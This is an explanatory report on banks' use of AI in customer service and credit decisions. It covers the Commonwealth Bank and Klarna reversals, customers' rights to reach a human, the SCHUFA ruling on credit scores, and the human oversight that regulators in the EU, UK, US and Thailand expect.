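The bank put the voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The bot found out what each caller wanted and directed the call accordingly. On 29 July the bank confirmed it was cutting 45 jobs as it moved some tasks to AI (Reuters, 2025). The union counted 90 job cuts in all, including jobs answering customers' online messages.

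The bank argued that the bot was reducing the calls its staff had to take. The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) puts the expected reduction at 2,000 calls a week. Even if that figure had been right, it doesn't seem to justify 45 redundancies. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week put in about 1,710 hours, so each call would have had to take about 50 minutes to account for those hours. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people, or a few more after allowing for breaks and training. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

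Staff told the union that calls were in fact increasing. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about its call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

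On 21 August, about three weeks after confirming the cuts, the bank reversed them. It said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The union was more specific, saying managers had admitted that they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. Matt Comyn, the chief executive, told the Australian Financial Review that the bank had apologised to the staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). Some of the 45 employees had worked at the bank for decades and had spent weeks wondering how they would pay their bills. All 45 could stay, move to another role or take a payment to leave.

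The bank continued to pursue AI. In February 2026 it disclosed that it now classed AI as a material risk, so its board sets limits on that risk every year, as it does for lending (iTnews, *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*). It also announced a A$90 million programme to teach staff AI skills. The union reported about 300 job cuts in February and 120 more in April, though it attributed only six of the April cuts to automation (The Business Times, *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*). In May, Comyn wrote that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers" (The Straits Times, *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*).

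AI has had a larger effect on the bank's contractors. People familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the bank had shed hundreds of workers from its chat support line (*Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Many worked for an outsourcing company near Johannesburg. One person put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank replied that it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in six months. The bank seems to have concluded that AI could replace far more people in chat than on the phone.

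### Klarna's reversal and what remained of it

Klarna stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. By the following spring, its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to company figures cited in EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year. Finextra's *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push* reports that the workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year because Klarna didn't replace people who left, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

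In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should know they would always be able to reach a human if they wanted to. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reports both remarks. Klarna lifted the hiring freeze and began recruiting for customer service.

Critics took this as a sign that the assistant had failed. It had reportedly stuck to its script and struggled with the nuances of customers' problems, according to MIT Sloan's *4 human financial services activities that AI can't do*. Isabella Loaiza, a researcher there who studies how AI complements workers, said frustrated people want to talk to a human about money. CX Foundation (2026) argues that service quality suffers when firms aim mainly for containment and deflection. These measure how many customers never reach an employee, so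 a customer who gives up can improve both figures.

Siemiatkowski rejected this reading and said that Klarna was giving AI more service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. A spokesperson said that the assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries and that repeat problems had fallen by 25%, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. If so, the assistant was solving many customers' problems and not just ending their enquiries, although Klarna chose which figures to publish. The recruits may not have taken work back from the AI, because Klarna wanted them to replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

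By November 2025 Klarna's assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people and had saved $60 million. Siemiatkowski told investors he didn't think hiring was the right approach for the company at that point, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported that in February 2026 he described a service in which AI answers the easy questions and human help becomes a "VIP experience". Klarna recruits some of its agents from its customers, who can do the work for a while, much as people drive for Uber.

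He also expected Klarna's total headcount to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He has maintained that nobody at Klarna lost a job to the assistant, since the company reduced outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled, but reducing outsourcing still meant less work for outsourced workers.

Klarna was still expanding its use of AI in November 2026, when it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and drafts emails. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* doesn't mention service staff, so the February plan remains the best guide to the company's position. Banks should be careful about copying the "VIP" part, because the customers who most need a person are often not the most profitable ones.

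### Bad forecasts and bad conversations

The Commonwealth Bank case is poor evidence that customers want human warmth, though commentators often cite it together with Klarna's reversal as proof. The bank misjudged how many calls it would get and how many people it needed to answer them, and it would have had the same problem even if every caller had liked the bot.

A bot can work well and still leave staff busier than expected. If 30 of every 100 calls are simple and take three minutes each, while the other 70 take ten minutes each, a bot that handles all the simple calls reduces the number staff take by 30% but their work by only 11%. If the harder calls then increase by 15%, perhaps because interest rates have changed or a scam is spreading, staff have more work than they did before the bot. Nobody outside the bank can tell whether this happened there, but a manager who looked only at the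 number of calls the bot answered would have missed it.

Klarna's problem was closer to a failure of the conversations themselves. But "lower quality" could mean that the assistant sounded cold or that it couldn't fix an unusual problem with a refund, and kinder wording would only have helped with the coldness.

The remedies differ too. To avoid a bad forecast, a bank can run the bot alongside its full staff for several months, including a busy period, and cut jobs only if total hours of work fall. To avoid bad conversations, it has to find the customers the AI serves badly and transfer them to a person. But a shortage of staff can easily make customers feel uncared for as well. A caller who has just lost her husband is unlikely to feel cared for if she is put in a 50-minute queue, even if the bot correctly recognises her situation.

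### Conversations that need a person

The FCA's definition of vulnerable customers includes people who find finance or technology difficult, as well as those affected by illness, bereavement or debt. Mondaq's *AI, Vulnerability and Customer Outcomes* describes research by the Payments Association, an industry body, which found that 59% of UK adults are vulnerable by this definition. A bank can't send more than half its customers to a specialist every time they ask for a balance, so it has to consider what a customer is trying to do as well as whether they are vulnerable.

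A bereaved customer may not know what to ask. A chatbot can list the documents a widow needs to close her husband's account, but an employee might notice that the mortgage is paid from it and suggest moving that payment first.

A customer in financial hardship may need an exception, such as a lower instalment than the standard plan offers, and the employee then needs the authority to grant it. Illness can raise questions of trust. If a man in hospital wants his daughter to pay his bills, the bank has to help quickly without giving her more control over his money than he intended.

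In cases of *domestic abuse*, a chatbot can do harm even when its answer is correct. For example, a woman may ask how to change her address, and the chatbot tells her, but the bank then sends the confirmation to an email account her partner reads. A trained employee can ask whether it is safe to write to her. In a survey of West Australians published in Bankwest's *Almost half of West Australians have experienced technology-facilitated abuse* (2026), 23% of millennials and 23% of Generation X said a partner had used banking information to monitor or control their spending. Four in ten of all respondents didn't consider it abuse to open a partner's banking app without permission. Customers whose partners monitor them this way may therefore never use the word "abuse" to a chatbot.

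A customer who has just discovered fraud needs software to block her card at once, then a person to find out what else the fraudster has persuaded her to do. Shame can make her reluctant to tell that person. Commonwealth Bank's own research found that scam victims often keep quiet (Martin, 2026, *Talking to someone could be the strongest scam defence, CBA finds*).

### When a machine is the better choice

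Shame can also make people prefer a machine. In the debt-collection experiment by Goetze and colleagues, people felt less judged by an AI than by a human. Someone who has gambled away the rent may find it easier to admit this to a chatbot than to an employee, at least at first.

Commonwealth Bank's subsidiary Bankwest has closed its branches and now serves about 60% of its customers through chat. Bankwest (2026) considers chat a private way for victims of domestic abuse to ask for help, since nobody in the next room can hear them. A partner who can open the app might still read the conversation. Not being overheard is a good reason for victims to type instead of phone, but it doesn't show that they would rather deal with a machine, because Bankwest's specialist support staff also answer in the chat.

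AI can also answer at any hour without a queue. For a customer who has just seen a strange withdrawal at 3 a.m., a bot that can freeze the card immediately is much better than a kind employee who starts work at nine.

The Payments Association's research found that vulnerable customers were often among the most frequent users of digital and AI tools, but were more than three times as likely to abandon a banking or payment task because the tool didn't meet their needs. They wanted it to be easier to reach a person when they needed one, but weren't asking firms to use less AI.

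### How a handover works and whom it misses

How well a handover from the AI to an employee works depends on what triggers it, how long the customer waits and what the employee knows when they take over.

Commonwealth Bank's current system works out what a customer wants and chooses who should respond. According to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*, it can leave simple questions to AI and send sensitive conversations to human specialists, whom AI helps by summarising the chat and suggesting replies. Bankwest's system passes on the whole conversation with a summary, hides card and tax numbers, and estimates the customer's mood from their wording.

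That last feature will help a customer who writes "I'm desperate", but it may do nothing for a widow who asks "How do I remove a second cardholder?" because her husband died on Sunday. The AI classifies this as a card question, answers it correctly and closes the chat. In May 2026, the bank resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations without the customer leaving the messaging channel, a measure by which the widow's chat could easily count as a success.

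Banks can offer customers a person to talk to without waiting for them to show distress. Some requests are reason enough, such as removing a cardholder, asking about a power of attorney or changing contact details soon after a password reset. Banks can also combine account signals, such as a salary stopping and a loan payment then failing. The simplest option is a visible button that lets customers ask for a person without explaining why.

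A bank can set these triggers generously because a needless handover only gives a customer an employee she didn't need, whereas a false alarm in fraud screening stops an honest customer's payment. If a bank wrongly passed on 500 chats and each took ten minutes, it would pay for about 83 hours of work, or £2,500 at £30 an hour. The extra chats could lengthen the queue for everyone else, so the bank has to hire enough staff to handle them.

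The summary can also be accurate but incomplete. "Customer wants to close joint account" leaves out the death of the customer's husband, which she mentioned four messages earlier. An employee who reads only that line may ask whether her husband agrees. Staff need the full conversation and a minute to read it before they reply, which is difficult if the bank judges them by how many chats they finish.

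### The right to reach a person

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether a customer can reach a person instead of a chatbot. In June 2025, EU consumers had no general right to insist on a human, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). Financial services are now a partial exception under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial contracts that consumers make remotely, such as online or by phone (dates from EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023).

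If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, a consumer can ask to deal with a person before signing the contract, and the firm must provide one. That person must use the same language as the information the firm has to give the consumer before the contract. The directive's introductory text, published by the Council of the European Union, adds that this help should be free and available during the firm's business hours, but it doesn't set a maximum waiting time.

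After signing, the consumer has this right only "in justified cases". The introductory text gives three examples: a contract renewal, major difficulties for the consumer, and a need for further explanation of the terms. It also says the request shouldn't place an undue burden on the firm.

Where a contract involves a series of operations, the directive also covers only the initial agreement, such as opening a current account, and not later deposits or withdrawals. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular financial product, as is the case for mortgages and most consumer loans, only those rules apply.

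The right is therefore stronger for a customer who is buying something than for one who is in trouble. Someone comparing savings accounts can insist on talking to a person. A customer who has just sent €4,000 to a fraudster would have to argue that this was a justified case under the original account agreement. A borrower who can't pay her mortgage may have to rely on a different law. Even when the right applies, it entitles the customer to an explanation, not to have a person review a refused loan.

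National governments had until 19 December 2025 to write the directive into their own law, but Ireland did not sign its regulations until 3 July 2026. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the Irish version as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot. It advises firms to give chatbot users a clear route to an employee and to train staff to take over.

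The directive doesn't apply in the UK, where the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for customers. Under the Duty, firms should consider whether customers can understand information and act on it, and Mondaq warns that digital services without an easy route to a person may create barriers for some customers. A British bank that hid its phone number behind a chatbot could therefore have to justify this to the regulator, but that wouldn't help a customer who needed to talk to someone that evening.

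## The SCHUFA ruling and the right to human review of a credit decision

A borrower who is refused a loan needs someone who can review her application and change the decision. In the EU, her right to such a review has long depended on whether the decision was automated, which is hard to establish when one company calculates her credit score and another refuses the loan.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed this problem in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency. Such agencies collect data on people's debts and payments and sell assessments to lenders. The December 2023 judgment made it much harder for a lender and an agency to avoid responsibility by blaming each other.

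### A refused loan and a score of 85.96%

In July 2018 a German woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank's EasyCredit service. The bank asked SCHUFA about her and received a score of 85.96%, which meant a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although she had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

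SCHUFA bases its scores on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. If 85.96% was her chance of repaying, about 86 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid. The bank could still have had a good business reason to refuse all 100, because fourteen defaults on loans of €5,000 could cost it up to €70,000, which might wipe out the interest it earned on the other 86. But it would then have turned away about 86 people who would have repaid.

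She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA outlined its methods in broad terms, kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions (CJEU, *Case C‑634/21*, 2023). A lender generally can't explain the score either, because it doesn't have the details. When the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA, she took the commissioner to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

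### Why the score counted as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

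The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In all three cases the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applied only if there was a decision, it was solely automated, and it significantly affected the woman. The CJEU held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Software had produced that result, so the second condition was easily met. The effect on her depended on what lenders did with the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender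 "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* points out that lawyers had long worried about the word "solely". Suppose a bank employee opens each application, sees a low score and clicks "refuse". If the click were the only decision, the bank could say that a person had made it, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number. The applicant would then have no rights under Article 22 against either. The CJEU wanted to close this gap, and under its ruling the automated decision has already been made when the employee clicks, so the click can't turn it into a human one. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that any people involved at the banks were following the scores for almost all credit decisions.

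The ruling doesn't cover every use of a score. If staff examine income, existing debts and security, and often lend to people with low scores, the score may not be decisive. The CJEU didn't specify how often decisions must match the score for it to count as decisive. Even a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because an employee who studied 100 weak applications carefully might still refuse 95 of them.

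A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of how its staff reach decisions. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises lenders to document how much weight they give the score and what else they consider. It warns that Article 22 is likely to apply if a lender uses a minimum score as a knock-out criterion.

### What the agency has to explain

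A person affected by an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in a February 2025 case. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

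According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm wouldn't be enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for another year" would help her more than a formula with 200 variables, and might let her show that the agency had the wrong moving date.

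Agencies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming trade secrecy. If Dun & Bradstreet thought an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

The Wiesbaden court applied this to SCHUFA on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must identify the data behind the woman's score, rank them by influence, explain why they help to predict repayment and describe how changing them would alter the score. It may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court told the Hessian commissioner to enforce this but let the commissioner choose how, and it allowed appeals. The ruling came more than seven years after the bank refused the loan, so it was of little use to her as a borrower.

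SCHUFA has since changed its method, in a reform that Huertas dates to 17 March 2026 in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new score uses twelve criteria, each with a published number of points, while the old system could draw on more than 250 factors. People can now add up their own score. SCHUFA plans to phase out the old system by the end of 2028, so until then lenders may keep using scores that are much harder to follow.

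### Proving that the score was decisive

The CJEU left national courts to determine whether a lender had drawn strongly on a score, and German courts disagreed about how to do it. A court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk was enough. One in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score had been decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. But the higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision. A refused customer would rarely have such proof, because the evidence was in the bank's files.

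Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden had largely ruled in their favour. The Federal Court overturned those rulings because the Dresden court had not established that the scores had harmed the four, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). The Dresden court must now hear the cases again.

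But the Federal Court also made harm easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a company someone's score and the company turned that person down around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* advises people to request a free copy of their SCHUFA data, which shows who received their scores, and to keep a dated record of refusals. A refused borrower can gather this evidence herself, whereas she could never have obtained the bank's internal notes.

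In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026), a lawyer in Berlin, compares the presumption to lightning and thunder, because when one closely follows the other, people may assume a connection. She welcomes this part of the ruling but objects that people can find out how an agency weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Her objection is strongest for errors, since someone who could check the weights before applying might find and correct a mistake that would otherwise lead a bank to refuse the loan.

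Germany has since added a provision on scoring, section 37a, to its Federal Data Protection Act. It took effect on 20 November 2026 and is meant to give agencies a firm legal basis for scoring, because the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the old one. Reuters reported that it obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. Hubrig expects it to keep the same threshold as the Federal Court's ruling, so the issue may well return to the courts. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, complained that the draft banned the use of address data without exception and failed to create legal certainty.

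### A right to have the lender look again

The SCHUFA ruling left borrowers with a practical difficulty, because the agency's employees can correct a score but can't grant a loan, and the bank employees who can grant one may not know why the score was low.

The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), makes the lender responsible for the review. It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers consumer credit of up to €100,000, including "buy now, pay later" loans and credit of less than €200. Its introductory text excludes mortgages, which have their own directive.

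Article 18(8), which Lawplayer reproduces, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can then demand a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic and risks, give their view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the loan decision.

The word "involves" makes this right much broader than the one in Article 22. It applies even if an employee spent an hour on the application, and the borrower doesn't have to prove that the score was decisive. The right doesn't entitle her to the loan, though, and a review is of little use unless the employee considers what she has told the bank, rather than just running the same data through the same software.

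If the review leads the lender to approve her loan, Article 18 also prevents it from later cancelling the loan or worsening its terms because it assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. The directive also restricts the information the lender can use in the assessment. For example, social networks don't count as an external source of information about her finances, according to a European Parliament summary.

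EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and some were late. Germany's parliament passed its act on 17 April 2026 (Noerr, *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026). Austria's parliament was still debating a bill on 21 May, when Markus Tschank of the Freedom Party objected that the directive forbids countries to keep stronger protections (Nationalrat, 2026). Delay matters because a borrower generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private bank. Until her country acts, she has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

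### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU's AI Act regulates the system that assesses borrowers rather than individual refusals. It classes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) adds that more autonomous systems need stronger oversight and that the people overseeing a system must have the authority to stop it. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output.

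Suppose an update to a bank's credit model doubles the refusal rate for self-employed applicants overnight. An overseer monitoring the overall figures could notice this and halt the model, which no applicant could do. Article 14 requires this kind of oversight, which the Financial Stability Board calls a human on the loop, but it doesn't give a refused applicant the right to have the bank review her case. The Consumer Credit Directive does give her that right, which the Board calls contestability.

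These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for credit assessment and similar systems as 2 December 2027. A bank's existing model may avoid the duties for longer, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A borrower refused credit in December 2026 therefore has to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

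### One applicant in Germany, the UK and the United States

Imagine a self-employed designer who asks a bank to lend her €5,000 to buy equipment for her home. A credit agency still lists a phone bill as unpaid, although she paid it two years ago. Her credit score is therefore too low, and the bank's software rejects her application within a minute.

*In Germany*, she can ask the bank to explain the assessment. She can send proof that she paid the bill, and an employee has to review the refusal. She can also ask SCHUFA to correct its record and explain the score. Because the bank refused her straight after receiving the score, a court would presume that the score was decisive. She should probably contact both the bank and SCHUFA, since a corrected record will also help with her next application.

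*In the UK*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, which had banned solely automated decisions with three exceptions. A lender can now make these decisions without meeting one of the exceptions, although much stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health information. But it must tell the designer about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

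Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An employee who clicked "refuse" without looking wouldn't count. In its guidance on AI, the UK data protection regulator expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other information, and to have the authority and competence to override it. If an employee reviewed the designer's case this way before refusing her, she has no right under the Act to a second review, though she would still have one in Germany.

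It is less clear whether a British credit agency makes a decision when it produces a score. TLT's *SCHUFA case* describes the CJEU's ruling as potentially significant for both agencies and lenders. British courts may take EU judgments given after 2020 into account, but they don't have to follow them.

*In the United States*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the lender's reasons. The lender must generally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. If the lender rejected her because of an unpaid phone bill, it can't tick "insufficient income" on a standard form instead.

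The CFPB clarified in 2023 that this applies to lenders that use AI. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but as Guda and colleagues explain, the duty itself is in Regulation B, the Act's detailed rules, and is still in force. The designer can use the reasons to find the mistake and dispute it with the credit agency. No federal rule requires the lender to have a person review her application, so she may have to wait for the correction and apply again.

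| | Germany | UK | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she learn why the bank refused? | Yes, with an explanation of the assessment | Yes, with information about the automated decision | Yes, the main reasons |
| Software refused her. Must a person review it if she asks? | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employee clicked "refuse" without looking. Must a person review it? | Yes | Yes | No |
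| An employee properly considered the score and refused her. Must a person review it again? | Yes | Not under the 2025 Act | No |

American protection against discrimination has also weakened. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the parts of Regulation B that supported liability for *disparate impact*, which arises when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed to the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. A credit model might never use race but still refuse far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar repayment records. A refused applicant would receive accurate reasons for her own refusal, but they wouldn't reveal the pattern, and the pattern would now be harder for her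 to challenge under the Act.

### Cost, prejudice and redress

Lenders may object to the expense of human review, but it costs much less when applicants have to request it than when staff review every refusal. In a hypothetical example, a bank refuses 10,000 applications a month and one refused applicant in 20 asks for a review. If each review takes half an hour and staff cost €30 an hour, the bank spends €7,500 a month, or 75 cents per refusal. Reviewing every refusal would cost €150,000 a month.

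The objection is stronger for small loans. Half an hour of an employee's time costs €15, which is trivial on a loan of €20,000 but could exceed what a lender earns on a €200 purchase. Since the directive covers credit this small, some lenders may charge more for small loans or stop offering them to people likely to be refused.

Another objection is that human review may bring back the prejudice that automation was supposed to remove. A reviewer may see the applicant's name or hear her accent, and could be more willing to believe people like himself. Software can discriminate too, for instance by using an address as a rough stand-in for ethnic origin, but it at least applies the same formula to everyone. The people who ask for a review also may not be those who most need one. At Bank of America, cardholders who had help from a lawyer or journalist were more likely to get a mistake corrected.

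Defenders of review can reply that it provides redress. One false entry made the designer's score wrong, and a more accurate model using the same record would have repeated the mistake. An employee who reads her receipt can correct it. Review can provide this redress even if reviewers are no better than the model at predicting who will repay, which is a separate question that experiments can test.

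When people review only refusals, a prejudiced reviewer can't take away loans the software has granted, but he can hand out the extra approvals unfairly. For example, 100 applicants from each of two groups might ask for a review with equally good grounds. If he approves 20 from one group and 10 from the other, 30 people are better off, but the gap between the groups has grown by 10 loans. A bank would notice this only if it kept the results of its reviews and compared them by group. It could also limit favouritism by having reviewers check the disputed facts first, recalculate the score with the corrected data, and give written reasons whenever they depart from the new result.

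## Which banking functions supervisors reserve for people

A refused borrower has to ask for a human review, but supervisors can require banks to involve people even if no customer complains. Some of their rules require a person to make the decision. Others let software decide as long as a person can intervene. The rest hold a person accountable for the outcome, even if that person never saw the decision.

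A bank may be allowed to let AI decide on small loans without anyone reading the applications. It may still need an employee who can halt the model and a manager who must explain any failure to the regulator.

### Thailand's list of approvals

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, released a policy on AI risk on 12 September 2025. According to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), the policy requires human participation or oversight whenever banks use AI for "strategic functions". These include approving credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals and transfers.

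That list covers most of what a bank does for its customers, so it matters a lot whether people participate in the work or only oversee it. *Banks in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from the research arm of the Thai bank Krungsri, describes a similar choice. It suggests a human in the loop for high-impact cases such as large loans. The other option is a "human over the loop", its term for a human on the loop.

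On this reading, an employee participates in a lending decision by approving the loan before the customer gets the money. An employee who oversees lending lets the software approve loans, watches the results and steps in if something looks wrong. Krungsri also recommends a circuit breaker to pause the AI if, for example, it started approving loans that didn't meet the bank's criteria.

People can realistically participate in large business loans, but there are far too many everyday transfers for that, so a bank would have to rely on oversight for nearly all of them. The policy therefore reserves less for people than the list suggests.

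The guidance is also less binding than Kang's word "required" implies. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) describes the document as voluntary. Mondaq's *Comprehensive Policy* explains that some of Thailand's industry-specific guidelines aren't legally binding, but that regulators expect firms to follow them. A bank would probably be unwise to ignore such guidelines from its own supervisor. The central bank's June 2025 draft also made boards of directors responsible for approving their firms' AI risk policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bank of Thailand closes consultation on draft Policy on Risk Management*.

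Kang applies the policy to the AI agents that now write banks' software. An agent that changes the code setting the minimum score for a loan can affect thousands of approvals at once. Under his proposed framework, a person would approve the agent's approach before it wrote such code, then approve the finished code before it went live. In his fictional bank, this takes about four hours, compared with eight minutes for a minor internal change that needs no approval. These times are illustrations, and no bank has yet tested the framework. But the approach makes sense, because an employee who carefully approves each loan can still be using a minimum score that nobody checked.

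### Checks at several points in Europe

In May 2026, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), told Bloomberg that people should check the results of AI credit assessments at numerous points in the process, not just at the end, The Business Times reported. The EBA writes detailed rules for banks in the EU.

Suppose an AI system copies a borrower's income from her payslips, estimates her spending, calculates a score and drafts a loan offer. If each step is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 81 of every 100 files will contain no mistakes. If the system copies the income wrongly, an employee who reads only the draft offer may find it consistent, because the spending estimate, the score and the offer all rely on the same wrong figure. Someone who compared the income with the payslips at the start could find the error within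 a minute.

The EBA officials didn't specify where the checks should go. They probably belong where a mistake is still easy to see and later steps don't yet depend on it. Merkeviciute also said more complex models need more human control, so that the bank can explain the outcome to its regulator. She wants bankers to always be able to explain to customers how the bank used AI and reached its result.

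The EBA accepts much more automation in identity checks. Its policy expert Alain Otaegui said the technology already exists to automate them fully, but that banks must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". An employee doesn't have to look at every passport, but someone should notice if 300 new customers submit passport photos with the same background in one night. Each application might pass on its own, so only a person or system looking at all of them would see the pattern. The person overseeing the checks would also need the authority to stop new accounts from opening.

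These remarks were made in an interview and aren't binding on banks as a regulation would be. The EBA has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers provide adequate oversight, and those authorities can press individual banks on this.

The checks also need staff, often in the departments that banks hope to shrink. HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would let it reduce its middle and back offices. Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. Some of these jobs may have little to do with oversight, but a bank estimating its savings from automated credit assessments should subtract the wages of the people who check them.

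### Deciding whether to report money laundering

UK law requires a particular person to decide whether a bank reports suspected money laundering. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect it must tell the bank's nominated officer, usually called the money laundering reporting officer. If the officer knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, they must report it to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. An officer who fails to report without a reasonable excuse can face up to five years in prison.

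English courts have interpreted suspicion as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A model can give a customer's payments a risk score of 83 out of 100, but someone still has to consider what might explain the payments. A restaurant that deposits unusually large amounts of cash in August may be laundering money, or it may be near a beach and have more customers in summer. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require the bank's nominated officer to consider each internal report in the light of the relevant information the bank holds, and AI can help collect that information.

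A bank could divide the work like this:

| Stage | What AI may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Flag unusual payments | Set the rules and test them |
| Sorting alerts | Rank alerts and close likely false positives | Check samples of the closed alerts |
| Investigating | Collect account histories and summarise them | Question the evidence and tell the officer about any suspicion |
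| Deciding | Set out the evidence for and against | The officer decides whether to report |
| Reporting | Draft the report | The officer approves it |

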